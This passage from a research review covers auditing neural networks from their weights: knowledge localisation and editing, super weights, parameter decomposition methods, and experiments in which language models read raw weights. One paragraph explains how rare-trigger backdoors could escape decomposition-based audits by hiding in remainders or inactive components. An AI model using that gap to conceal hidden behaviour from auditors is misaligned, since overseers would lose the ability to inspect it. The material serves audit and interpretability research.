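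They then used an editing method called ROME, which changes one MLP matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer. If facts are stored where tracing finds them, edits at those layers should work best. At layer 6, the usual place to edit this model, the correlation between the tracing result and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13. Across all the layers they tried, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and including the tracing result explained only another 0.1 percentage points.

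ROME's average scores were above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tested other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit in one layer can override information the model has gathered in others. Tracing may still correctly show where the information is in an ordinary run. The experiments covered only short factual sentences in English and models of up to 6 billion parameters. But a developer who claims to have removed dangerous knowledge by editing the place where the model stores it is claiming both that the knowledge was stored there and that it is now gone,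 and an auditor needs separate evidence for each. Checking whether the knowledge is gone requires testing the model's answers, including its answers to reworded questions.

### Single parameters that seem indispensable

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that setting a single parameter to zero can destroy a model's ability to write text. In Llama-7B, this "super weight" is in row 3968 and column 7003 of one matrix in an early MLP layer. According to Apple, where the researchers worked, removing thousands of other unusually large weights does little damage, even when some are larger than the super weight.

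Finding a super weight takes one run of the model. Each output of a matrix is a sum of inputs multiplied by weights, so if input 7003 and output 3968 both spike, the weight that connects them is the likely cause. The resulting activation persists through the later layers and makes common function words less likely, and removing the super weight sharply raises their probability.

In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the removal test on ten models and concluded that the effect isn't universal. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between. The table shows six of the ten models.

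| Model | Weights set to zero | How the researchers chose them | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | Yu's coordinates | 13.09 | 47,951 |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | Yu's coordinates | 9.48 | 3,543 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | Yu's coordinates | 8.08 | Infinite |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 | Largest weights | 9.51 | 9.51 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 | Largest weights | 11.96 | 11.96 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | Largest weights | 12.21 | 12.21 |

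Removing the weights at Yu's coordinates made all five models tested that way collapse. Removing the largest weights from the other five caused no noticeable change. This doesn't show that those five lack super weights, because Yu and colleagues had never claimed that the largest weights were the critical ones. It does confirm that size is a poor guide to which weights are critical. Qwen2.5-1.5B's largest weights, at 1.20, were bigger than OLMo-1B's, at 0.83, yet removing them had no noticeable effect.

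Wesel (2025) tested other models more fairly in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, though a company blog post is weaker evidence. Wesel looked for activation spikes in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many subnetworks ("experts"). All the models had spikes, but only Qwen3-MoE stopped writing coherent text when Wesel set the suspected weights to zero. Some spikes appeared only with the original demonstration prompt. The three critical weights in Qwen3-MoE were in experts that *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* had already identified as indispensable. In that study, removing three of 6,144 experts made a Qwen3 model's output repetitive. Super weights therefore exist in several models, but it isn't clear how common they are.

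Subramanian and colleagues also tried training only the supposed super weights of OLMo-1B. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell from 60.65% to about 25%, the level expected from guessing. When they instead trained 4,096 random positions in the same layers, accuracy rose to 64.18%, though they ran that comparison only once. They trained between 100 and 8,192 weights, whereas Yu and colleagues list only two super weights for this model, so the result mostly concerns large weights in general.

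Neither experiment links a super weight to a particular fact or skill. Removing one damages nearly everything the model does, so an auditor can learn very little about any specific behaviour from its importance.

### Choosing what to test

Ordinary training rarely produces exact zeros, so an auditor of a dense model can't expect to rule out an input's influence as easily as in the hand-written Breakout network. A very small entry in one attention table doesn't rule out that influence, because the same information may travel by another path.

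Comparing two versions of a model looks more promising. A rank-8 adapter adds at most eight pairs of directions to a matrix, however large the matrix is. An auditor could quickly project all of them onto the vocabulary and, judging by the GPT-2 result, might learn the topic of the extra training. The word list would suggest which prompts to try, but the auditor would have to run the model to find out what it now does with that topic. A list with nothing suspicious would be weak evidence that the adapter is harmless, since the projection misses changes that act only through later layers.

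## Splitting trained weights into separately active components

Reading weights one at a time fails partly because a single weight can serve several unrelated purposes. Parameter decomposition instead writes each weight matrix as a sum of simpler matrices, chosen so that only a few of them affect the output on any one input. If this works, an analyst can study only the matrices active on that input. The analyst is still studying the model's own weights, because the simpler matrices add up to them.

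Parameter decomposition has three main versions: attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD, January 2025), stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD, June 2025) and adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD, May 2026). Largely the same researchers developed all three, most recently at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

### A score split into two components

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) sets out three requirements for splitting a model's parameters into components. The components must sum to the original parameters, the model should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. A component is simple if it involves few matrices and has low rank in each. The simplest kind is a rank-one matrix, which has one input direction V and one output direction U, like each term of a singular value decomposition.

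In the first worked score, s = 3·x1 − 2·x2, the inputs can be any numbers. The weights (3, −2) split into A = (3, 0) and B = (0, −2).

| Input (x1, x2) | From A | From B | Score | What an analyst can remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 0 | 3 | B |
| (0, 1) | 0 | −2 | −2 | A |
| (2, 3) | 6 | −6 | 0 | Both together, but neither alone |

The weights are also the sum of C = (3, 4) and D = (0, −6), but on the input (0, 1), C contributes 4 and D contributes −6, so the output depends on both. A and B are the better split because the output depends on only one of them for each of the first two inputs.

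On the input (2, 3), the contributions of A and B cancel, so removing both leaves the correct score of 0, but removing only B gives 6. Under SPD and VPD, a component therefore counts as unimportant on an input only if the output stays the same when an analyst removes it wholly or partly, in any combination with the other unimportant components. By that standard, A and B are both important here.

### From attributions to random ablations

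In APD, every component was as large as the whole model, so 100 components took 100 times the memory. The method estimated each component's importance from gradients, kept the k most important ones, and trained those to reproduce the model's output without the rest. Besides the high memory use, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey point out that someone has to choose k in advance, although nobody knows the right number for a real model. They also note that APD worked only for a narrow range of settings, even in toy models, and that gradients often predict the effect of removing a component poorly.

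SPD splits each matrix into rank-one subcomponents:

W ≈ U1·V1ᵀ + U2·V2ᵀ + … + UC·VCᵀ

A subcomponent of a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix takes 2,000 numbers to describe. A matrix can have more subcomponents than dimensions, so each of the three colours stored in two neurons could have its own subcomponent.

For each subcomponent, a very small network learns to predict its causal importance g on the current input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary). SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a random mask:

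m = g + (1 − g)·r, where r is a random number between 0 and 1

If g is 1, the mask is always 1 and the subcomponent stays intact. If g is 0.8, the mask lies between 0.8 and 1, and if g is 0, it can take any value from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the importance networks together to reduce a weighted sum of four losses.

| Loss | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Average of (W − ΣU·Vᵀ)² over all the parameters |
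| Random reconstruction | D(original output, output with every matrix masked) |
| Layerwise reconstruction | The same, masking one matrix at a time and averaging over the matrices |
| Importance minimality | Sum of g^p over all subcomponents, for a chosen p above 0 |

D measures the difference between two outputs. For language models it is usually the KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The minimality loss penalizes high importances, so a high g lowers the total loss only if removing the subcomponent would damage the output. Without this penalty, the importance networks could set every g to 1, and SPD would never test whether anything is removable. In the worked example, suppose both importances are 0 on the input (2, 3). The masked score is then 6·(mA − mB), which is wrong by 2 on average. Raising both importances to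 1 eliminates the error but adds 2 to the minimality loss.

The researchers tested SPD on small networks whose mechanisms they already knew. It recovered the mechanisms in all the networks they had used for APD, and in two harder ones that APD struggled with. One of the harder networks compresses five inputs into two numbers, passes these through a matrix that leaves them unchanged, and expands them back to five. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) shows a decomposition of this network in which the first and last matrices each have one subcomponent per input, and the middle matrix has two that are always active. Only the sum of those two is meaningful, because many other pairs would add up to the same matrix.

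Christensen and Riggs later applied SPD to transformers. In a small transformer trained for the purpose, they identified induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. They also decomposed one layer of GPT-2 small. Vigouroux and Sharkey point out that this work used isolated prompts, so nothing determined how the components should behave on other text. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, add that nobody had checked whether an SPD decomposition still works when the worst combination of components is removed, not just a random one.

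### Choosing the removals adversarially

As in the proofs computed from weights, small effects that normally cancel can add up in the worst case. Suppose a model has 1,000 subcomponents that it doesn't need on a given input, half of which raise a score by 0.01 and half of which lower it by 0.01. Random masks typically cause an error of about 0.09, but a mask that removes only the 500 that lower the score causes an error of 5. Random tests would almost never find that combination. Analysts, however, choose which components to remove. Someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove a particular group, whose effects might not cancel.

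When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition of a language model without adversarial masks, a search could find masks that made its predictions worse than random guessing. VPD therefore adds a loss for the worst masks that an optimiser can find:

adversarial loss = max over r of D(original output, masked output)

The optimiser changes the values of r step by step to increase the error, while the rest of training changes the subcomponents and their importances to reduce it. To save computation, the optimiser keeps its masks from one batch of text to the next and updates them three times per batch. When the researchers evaluate the finished decomposition, they restart the search from scratch and run it for more steps.

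VPD also penalizes subcomponents that are active too often. The researchers wanted such a penalty because some subcomponents had seemed to take part in two unrelated computations. The row (3, −2) is already a rank-one matrix, so SPD's loss does not favor splitting it into A and B. Suppose a batch contains three inputs like (1, 0) and three like (0, 1). The unsplit row is important six times, while A and B are important three times each, so the minimality loss is the same either way. The new penalty is s·log2(1 + s) for each subcomponent, where s is its total importance over the batch. This gives 16.8 for the unsplit row and 12 for A and B together.

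For each matrix, VPD keeps whatever the subcomponents fail to capture as a remainder, so the subcomponents and the remainder sum exactly to the original weights. Training treats the remainder as unimportant on every input, so the model should work without it.

Surviving the worst removals is a stricter standard of faithfulness than surviving random ones, but requiring full robustness would be too strict. In a network with superposition, the 1,000 small effects might be harmless interference, but a search that chose masks separately for every input could combine them into a large error. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the search use the same masks for a whole batch of text, so it has to exploit flaws that recur across inputs. They don't know how much robustness is enough. They suggest that a decomposition should withstand the removals an analyst would realistically make,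 but no one has set a threshold for this.

### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer trained on the Pile, a large collection of English text and code. The model has 67 million parameters, 28 million of them in the 24 matrices they decomposed. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, and 9,972 were live at the end, with an average importance above one millionth. On average, 205 were important at any one token, about 2% of the live ones.

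The table shows how well the model predicts new text with different parts switched on. The last column gives the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Parts used (without the remainder) | Loss | Training compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Important ones, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 26.9% |
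| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

With about 205 subcomponents per token, the probability of the correct next token is roughly 20% lower on average than in the original model, which is respectable for such a sparse description. But loss falls very slowly towards the end of training, so this modest rise in loss is equivalent to undoing nearly nine tenths of the training. An auditor could use such a description for the model's common behaviour, but should be more careful with anything the model learned late.

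The adversarial results are more worrying. After 20 steps of searching for masks that damage the output, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83, which means that the probabilities of the original's likely next tokens had fallen by more than half on average. The divergence rose to 3.8 after 80 steps and 25.3 after 160. A model that ignored its input and gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. A longer search can therefore still find supposedly unimportant parts whose removal leaves the model worse than uniform guessing, which is the problem VPD was meant to fix. Some of this divergence may come from otherwise harmless interference that the search has aligned, but the researchers suspect that much better robustness is achievable.

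VPD raised the loss by about 0.32 to 0.42 in every test, while the results for transcoders depended heavily on the test conditions. Transcoders trained on the original model's activations raised the loss by as little as 0.18 when tested on those activations, so the best of them beat VPD under those conditions. When errors from earlier layers carried over into later ones, the same kind of transcoder raised the loss by about 2.9 to 3.5.

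VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting, in which a method with more capacity divides one general feature into several narrow ones. Giving VPD up to eight times as much capacity didn't increase the number of live subcomponents. When the researchers matched units from small and large runs, 57.0% of the smaller transcoder's features had more than one counterpart in the larger one, compared with 2.7% of VPD subcomponents. This second comparison is weaker evidence because VPD runs don't match each other closely in the first place.

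The researchers repeated VPD from different random starting points and paired each subcomponent's directions with the most similar ones in another run. The average similarity was 0.48 for output directions and 0.52 for input directions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Untrained subcomponents scored 0.13, and transcoders trained in the usual way scored 0.81. For whole rank-one matrices, which need both directions to match, VPD scored only 0.28. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that there may be many equally faithful decompositions of one network. If so, two auditors could produce different but equally faithful lists of components, and they would have to compare predictions instead, such as how a particular edit changes the output.

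### Tracing a prediction through the components

In the web version of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) use the same decomposition to follow particular computations. Their first example is an attention layer. Such layers have usually been analysed head by head, but most subcomponents in this one span several heads. For each pair of query and key subcomponents, the researchers calculated how strongly the pair directs attention to tokens at each distance, using only the weights and one measured sign for each subcomponent. One pair directed attention strongly towards the most recent tokens in several heads. Removing its query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other query subcomponent changed the average attention very little.

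This is a good example of static analysis correctly predicting behaviour. It also suggests that someone who labelled each head separately would have described the same computation several times, perhaps without noticing.

The researchers use an attribution graph to trace a prediction through the whole model. Its nodes are the subcomponents that matter for that prediction, and its lines show how strongly each directly affects another on the given prompt, as estimated from gradients. In the prompt "The princess lost her crown", for example, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The researchers looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that would preserve this prediction, first without adversarial masks and then with them.

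| Graph | Subcomponents | P("her") with only these | P("her") with adversarial masks on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen without adversarial masks | 6 | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |
| Chosen with adversarial masks | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

In the six-part graph, four subcomponents carry the information that a princess is female to the position of "lost", and the other two recognise the verb and make a pronoun likely. The graph also works for "The lady lost her crown". However, certain masks on other, supposedly irrelevant subcomponents reduce the probability of "her" to almost zero. Both small sets also make "her" more likely than the full model does, so they must leave out parts that favour other words.

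An auditor who found only the six-part circuit could truthfully report that it is enough to produce "her", but not that the model's choice of pronoun depends on nothing else. Braun and colleagues believe that the same problem affects much of the earlier research on circuits, in which researchers kept a small set of parts and switched off the others all at once. The larger graph is more faithful, but they didn't try to explain all 150 of its parts.

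The matching prompt about a prince gave a graph of 160 subcomponents, 95 of which also appear at the same positions in the princess graph. A smaller graph for "his" has six subcomponents, including some that respond to both men and women, though more often to men. When the researchers ran the princess prompt with only those six, the model predicted "his". They suggest that the male pronoun may be the default unless something contradicts it. This result is relevant to gender bias, but one pair of prompts can't show how the model treats men and women in general.

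The researchers also edited a subcomponent that is active on characters that begin an emoticon, such as a colon, but much less active when the same characters appear elsewhere. They replaced its output direction with the direction for the letter "o", so that the model would turn every emoticon into a surprised face. The edit worked, with some side effects. A conventional adapter trained on 947 examples produced the "o" with fewer side effects, both near the emoticons and in other text. An adapter trained on ten examples had fewer side effects than the edit near the emoticons but more in other text. The researchers acknowledge that they picked an easy case, but the edit still shows that they had correctly identified something the subcomponent does.

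### Decomposing only the part of interest

An auditor with a specific concern may not need to decompose the whole model. Vigouroux and Sharkey's targeted decomposition is designed to find only the mechanisms the model uses on chosen text, called the target data. Running SPD or VPD on the target data alone would leave the components arbitrary in every direction that data doesn't use, because a weight that never receives a non-zero input can take any value without affecting the result. Removing those components could then have unpredictable effects on other text.

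Targeted decomposition therefore trains on two streams of text at once. On the target data, the subcomponents have to reproduce the model's output even when the search removes the remainder. On ordinary text, the remainder is always on and handles everything the target data doesn't use. The minimality loss covers both streams, which also trains the subcomponents to stay inactive on ordinary text unless the model needs them there. In a toy network with 100 known mechanisms, the method found the three targeted ones in about 500 training steps, compared with 2,500 for a full decomposition.

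In a larger test, Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages, in the same four-layer language model. They found 1,638 subcomponents, using about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. A model consisting only of these subcomponents stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, with a KL divergence of about 0.6, but the divergence was at least 2 on every other language they tested. On English text, the reduced model tended to predict "the" repeatedly.

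Removing CSS ability while keeping the model's other abilities was harder, because many of the 1,638 subcomponents are also active on other text. The researchers had to pick out the ones that are rarely active outside CSS. One of these responds to indentation in CSS but not in Python. Removing such subcomponents one at a time made predictions worse on CSS and left predictions on other languages unchanged.

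The researchers also studied a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings, about the size of GPT-2 small. The model had memorised two conventional lines of code, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". A decomposition targeting these lines gave 248 subcomponents, some of which affected only one of the two. Removing those erased either completion while barely changing the model's behaviour on other text (a KL divergence below 0.01). The researchers then swapped the output directions within two pairs of subcomponents, and the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". Training had not optimised the components for this swap, and the researchers tried no other pairs, so its success is fairly strong evidence that they had found where the model associates each library with its abbreviation.

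The number of components depends heavily on the target text. In the four-layer model, targeting the two import lines gives 77 subcomponents, but the same lines activate 1,708 in the full decomposition. Vigouroux and Sharkey explain that subcomponents merge if they always act together on the target data. A great many do when the data is only two short prompts. An auditor therefore can't use the number of components to measure how complicated the model's own mechanism is.

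Redundancy is a more serious problem for claims about removal. If a model can do something in two ways, the minimality loss favours keeping one and leaving the other in the remainder. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a toy network that performs the same copying task twice, and the decomposition missed many of the duplicate parts. They found no sign of this for the import lines in the 12-layer model, but they did find preliminary evidence that the CSS decomposition had missed some mechanisms. So even if a developer removes every component found for a dangerous skill, another mechanism for that skill may remain.

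Sparse weight decomposition (SWD), an alternative from August 2026, takes much less compute. It approximates each weight matrix as the product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros. This product is also a sum of rank-one parts, but SWD keeps the parts simple by limiting their non-zero entries instead of learning when the model needs them. It reportedly matches transcoders on single matrices with less than 1% of their training data, and one variant needs no data at all. Researchers have applied SWD to models of up to 27 billion parameters, roughly 300 times the size of the largest model on which targeted decomposition has been used.

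SWD takes less compute but provides weaker evidence of faithfulness. Its circuits have to be sufficient and necessary for chosen tasks, but the six-part princess circuit shows how a sufficient circuit can still be misleading. Replacing all the matrices at once also requires further training of the non-zero values, so the parts no longer add up exactly to the weights the auditor received.

### Larger models, rare behaviour and labels

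Bushnaq and colleagues were partly right when they said in 2025 that SPD removed the main barriers to decomposing language models. SPD's successor decomposed a language model within a year, but the same group then found that SPD had serious faults at that scale that hadn't appeared in the toy models.

The amount of computation required is still a major barrier. VPD's importance network is an eight-layer transformer. The dimensions in the paper imply that it has about 540 million parameters, 19 times as many as the matrices it helps to decompose. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training this network alone took about twice as much computation as training the language model. If the same ratio held for a 70-billion-parameter model, the importance network would need 1.3 trillion parameters. A better design might need far fewer, but nobody has shown this yet.

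Someone also has to adjust about six settings for each new model, three of them extensively. Researchers can see when a setting is wrong in a toy network because they know the correct components, but in a language model they have only indirect measures, such as the reconstruction loss and the effect of adversarial masks. Vigouroux and Sharkey estimate that frontier models are several orders of magnitude larger than anything decomposed so far, and warn that researchers would have no known answer to guide them. Judging by these results, full decomposition isn't close to ready for frontier models. Targeted decomposition is more practical, though so far only on small models.

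VPD, like the other methods that depend on ordinary text, can miss backdoors with rare triggers, and a larger computing budget wouldn't solve this. If a subcomponent served only a backdoor whose trigger occurs once in ten million tokens, its average importance would fall below the cut-off of one in a million, and the researchers would count it as dead. If the trigger never occurred in the text, the exact sum would still include the backdoor's weights, but they might be in the remainder or scattered over parts with other functions, where an auditor might not find them.

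Labelling adds another source of error. Google's language model Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled each of the 10,000 most active subcomponents in about eight words, based on up to 30 examples and some statistics about the surrounding tokens. While tracing circuits, the researchers noticed that several labels left out part of what a component does. One group of subcomponents is active just after the start of a text, but this isn't in their labels. The researchers also traced the graphs by hand, for only a few prompts. An auditor could use the labels to search for relevant components, but would need to test any component that a conclusion depends on.

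None of these experiments addressed an audit question. The researchers didn't plant a flaw for others to find, measure how often the method raises a false alarm, or test a developer's claim about a model. The closest experiment was erasing the numpy completion, which resembles checking whether an edit has removed some knowledge. But the researchers chose the knowledge, made the edit and evaluated it themselves.

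Braun and colleagues suggest decomposing only the difference between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning, which would suit an auditor better. The result might show what fine-tuning added, and there would probably be less to decompose than in a whole model. They haven't tried it, and the auditor would still need text that brings out the new behaviour so that the importance network could learn which parts produce it.

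## Tests in which language models read raw weights

Parameter decomposition requires a long training run for every model an auditor wants to examine. Printing the weights and asking a language model what the network does would take much less compute. Takehi and colleagues published their experiments with GPT-6 Astra on 2 November 2026, according to Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování*. They called the approach weight-space programming and released complete logs, including the prompts, Astra's answers and the edited networks. The table gives their main reading and repair tasks, mostly as Kundu summarises them.

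| Task | Network | What Astra could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 4 networks, about 17,000 weights each | Printed weights only | 4 of 4, one attempt each |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | 3 networks, 23,824 weights each | Printed weights only | 3 of 3 |
| Name a text model's training language and find its copying heads | Middle layers of 3 models, 7.2 million weights each | Python | Language right in 6 of 6 attempts, all copying heads found |
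| Repair a driving policy that stalls on a ramp | 171,664 weights | A single reply | Success in all 1,024 test episodes |
| Improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at maths | About 750 million weights | Python and up to 50 batches of practice problems | 7.9% to 48.1% on the MATH-500 test |

Astra failed one reading task, picking out a sycophantic language model from the weights alone. Its successes involved very different amounts of reading. Astra worked only from text for the games and shapes, but for the maths repair it could analyse the weights with code and test its edits. The successful repair session took about 20.3 hours, according to the Russian business magazine Инк.

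Most results rest on one to four attempts, and the original post doesn't include its grading rules. Kundu lists no controls for the original study, although Goworek and colleagues mention one with shuffled weights. Other researchers soon repeated the experiments with more attempts and controls.

### Shuffled weights and a map of the first layer

Goworek and colleagues showed Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 the four game networks three times each. Both models named the right game in all 12 cases. For the image generators, Astra named the right shape in all nine cases and Claude in eight. When the researchers shuffled the values within each weight matrix, both models did no better than chance, so their answers depended on how the weights were arranged, not only on the prompt or the size of the network.

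The scrambled-weight control was even more useful with weaker models. With intact weights, DeepSeek-V4-Pro named the right game or shape in 11 of 28 cases (39%), and Qwen3.8-27B named the right game in 50 of 132 (38%). With scrambled weights, DeepSeek was still right in 4 of 14 cases (29%), compared with 17 of 116 (15%) for Qwen. Qwen was probably getting some information from the weights, while DeepSeek may have been mostly guessing. DeepSeek answered "Pac-Man" for seven of the eight scrambled game networks, with a median confidence of 80%.

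Shuffling destroys every pattern in a matrix at once, so the control can't show which pattern a reader used. One pattern in these networks is very easy to find. Their input is a 10 × 10 board with a separate channel for each kind of object, such as the player, rewards and obstacles, and the prompt says which channel is which. In training, each change to a first-layer weight is proportional to

(error signal at the hidden unit) × (value of the input)

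If a kind of object never appears in a cell, the input for that object and cell is always 0, and its weights keep their small starting values. The sizes of the first-layer weights therefore form a map of where each kind of object appeared. Sean Goedecke, one of the critics whom Goworek and colleagues cite, showed that a few lines of code can draw this map. A person can then see Breakout's paddle as a row along the bottom, Pong's as a column, and the corridors of the Pac-Man maze.

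To test whether Astra could read more than the map, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that the original study hadn't used. One was Whac-A-Mole, and they designed the other two. They showed Astra each network three times.

| Game | What Astra recovered | What it missed | Its name for the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| An asteroid falls towards a ship that fires at it | A target on the bottom row, moving hazards on the way, "up" has no effect | The ship fires the hazards | Frogger (3 of 3) |
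| Whac-A-Mole, where the player hits a mole by choosing "do nothing" | Nine holes in a 3 × 3 grid, some of them dangerous | How the player hits a mole | Whac-A-Mole (3 of 3) |
| A shooter on the middle row, where "up" and "down" fire | The layout of the board | Firing (2 of 3 runs), and that missed shots wrap around the board (all runs) | Something like Asterix (2 of 3) |

Astra read the layout from the weights rather than guessing it. An earlier Whac-A-Mole network had learned to use only six of the nine holes, and Astra identified exactly those six. Astra also inferred something other than the layout once, in a run on the shooter game. It reasoned that if the player never leaves the middle row but "up" and "down" have strong weights of their own, those actions must do something other than move the player. It concluded with 64% confidence that they fire.

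However, an auditor usually wants to know what a system does, and Astra mostly missed that. It even misidentified the action that hits a mole as one the player avoids. A reader who correctly names the game and knows where the rewards are still can't say much about behaviour without knowing which action collects them.

### Answers that follow familiar benchmarks

Kundu tested Claude Opus 5.5 on networks without such a map. His Atari networks read the console's 128 bytes of memory, whose order is unrelated to positions on the screen. Claude still named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts. It identified Pong and Freeway every time and Breakout in four of five attempts, but never Ms. Pac-Man.

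Claude correctly found which bytes had the largest weights, then matched them to published lists it remembered of what each byte stores. In Breakout, for example, byte 99 holds the ball's horizontal position. Claude also found the important bytes for Ms. Pac-Man, but remembered no list that fitted them. An auditor could look for the largest weights in an unfamiliar system, because the weights show which inputs have large direct effects. Matching those inputs to their meanings works only if someone has already documented them.

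Kundu's next experiment shows how strongly a network's shape can influence the answer. He trained networks on four standard control tasks and added unused inputs and outputs so that all four networks had eight inputs and four outputs. This happened to be the usual shape for LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task. Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts, and when it was wrong, its confidence still averaged about 82%.

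He repeated the test with ten inputs and five outputs. These dimensions happened to match another benchmark, which Claude incorrectly named in 21 of 28 attempts. In the other seven, it noticed that some inputs might be unused, and it answered correctly each time. In one of these, it reasoned that an unused input gets no training signal, so its weights should keep their initial geometric pattern. It counted six inputs without that pattern and named a task with six inputs. Claude could evidently recognize signs of unused inputs, but it usually settled on a familiar answer before looking for them.

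The same thing happened with other kinds of network. Given image generators that draw circles, Claude said in all seven attempts that they draw handwritten digits. It said every text model was trained on English, including those trained on Python code and romanised Japanese. It had measured a larger set of characters for the Python model than for the other two, but explained the difference away. In the same 15 runs, it always found the main copying head, and every head it named had a higher measured copying score than every head it didn't name.

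Claude called all 10 of Kundu's untrained networks untrained, so it doesn't invent a task for every file. But recognising an untrained network is fairly easy, and much easier than recognising what a trained network has learned. PyTorch, a common software library, by default draws a layer's starting weights from between −1/√n and 1/√n, where n is the number of inputs. With eight inputs the limit is 0.354, and a file whose values all stay within it looks untrained.

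In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed more directly separated reading the weights from relying on memory. In the standard class order of the CIFAR-10 image dataset, vehicles are at outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9, and animals are at the other six. The last layer of a trained network reflects this division because several hidden units push all the vehicle scores one way and all the animal scores the other. Ahmed renumbered the outputs to put the vehicles at 2, 4, 5 and 7, without changing the network's accuracy.

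Claude found the group at its new positions, so it had read the last layer correctly. But it then named the outputs by the standard order and misidentified all nine pairs of classes it interpreted, for example mistaking automobile and truck for deer and horse. If it had followed the visual features through the network to the outputs, the numbering wouldn't have mattered. This was a single run, but a similar error occurred without any renumbering. Claude described a satellite image classifier with 99.57% accuracy as a classifier of animal photos. It correctly linked a green feature to one output but called that output "frog" when it was "trees".

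Claude sometimes reasoned very well from the numbers. Given a network trained on black-and-white Japanese characters, it worked out that the images probably had no colour, although the prompt described them as colour images. If the three colour channels of every image are identical, training changes their weights by identical amounts, so any gap between those weights existed before training. Each first-layer unit in that network has 27 inputs, so its weights start between −0.192 and 0.192, and two of them can start at most 0.385 apart. The largest gap in the file was 0.367, which is within that limit.

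A gap above 0.385 would have ruled out black-and-white images, but colour images can also produce a smaller gap. The largest gap in a network that Ahmed trained on colour photos of food was 0.383. Claude then said with 80% confidence that the dataset was MNIST, the best-known collection of handwritten digits. That was also wrong, although the way Ahmed had prepared the images made them look slightly more like MNIST.

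The reader's confidence is also unreliable. When Ahmed shuffled the weights of the CIFAR-10 network, Claude's confidence fell from 90% to 45%, but it still named CIFAR-10 and cited the weights as evidence of natural colour images.

### Rewriting the weights without changing the function

Another way to test a reader is to change the weights in the file without changing what the network computes. In Kundu's Atari test, reordering the hidden units made little difference, and Claude named the right game in six of eight attempts. Cha, Kim and colleagues (2026) used stronger changes in *Function-Preserving Audits of Visual Weight Readers*, mainly to test programs trained to read weights. The weights came from small networks that each store one picture, taking a position as input and outputting the brightness or colour there. The reader has to say what the picture shows.

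The researchers reordered the hidden units and rescaled them by factors between 1/16 and 16. The table shows how often the readers recognised one of six shapes. Guessing would be right about 17% of the time.

| Reader | Original weights | Reordered and rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Uses summary statistics of the weights | 96.7% | 24.2% |
| Ignores the order of the units | 96.7% | 20.0% |
| Uses summary statistics after putting every unit on the same scale | 97.5% | 97.5% |
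| Looks at the network's outputs | 100% | 100% |

The first two readers would have scored very well in an ordinary test, but they had learned to recognise features of how the files were written, and those features changed even though the pictures didn't. Putting the weights into a standard form solved the problem here. The reader that used the network's outputs still did best, so an auditor who can run the network has good reason to do so.

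Accuracy can also stay the same while individual answers change. For networks that use sine functions, adding a full period to a unit's bias leaves the output unchanged, because sin(z + 2π) = sin(z). Cha and colleagues did this to networks that store 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. One published reader's answer changed for 7.3% of the images, but its overall accuracy stayed almost the same because new mistakes and new correct answers nearly cancelled out.

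Language models can give different answers to the same file, so Cha and colleagues asked two of them, Astra and Sol, about both versions of 60 networks, three times per version. Accuracy losses in such a sample don't necessarily show that the rewriting changed how the models answer. An auditor who compares one answer from before the rewriting with one from after could easily mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the weights, or the reverse.

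### Repairs that replace what the network learned

A successful repair seems to be better evidence of understanding than a correct name, because the edited network has to work. Kundu asked Claude to repair a policy for MountainCar, a task where an underpowered car must swing back and forth to climb a hill. His network always pushed right and never reached the top. Claude correctly noticed that the output for "push right" was always the largest, and that the engine's force (0.001) is weaker than gravity on the slope (up to 0.0025). Each of its five edits raised the success rate from 0% to at least 99.9%.

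The edits didn't correct the strategy the network had learned, though. Each one turned a hidden unit into a detector for the car's direction:

h = tanh(1000 · v)

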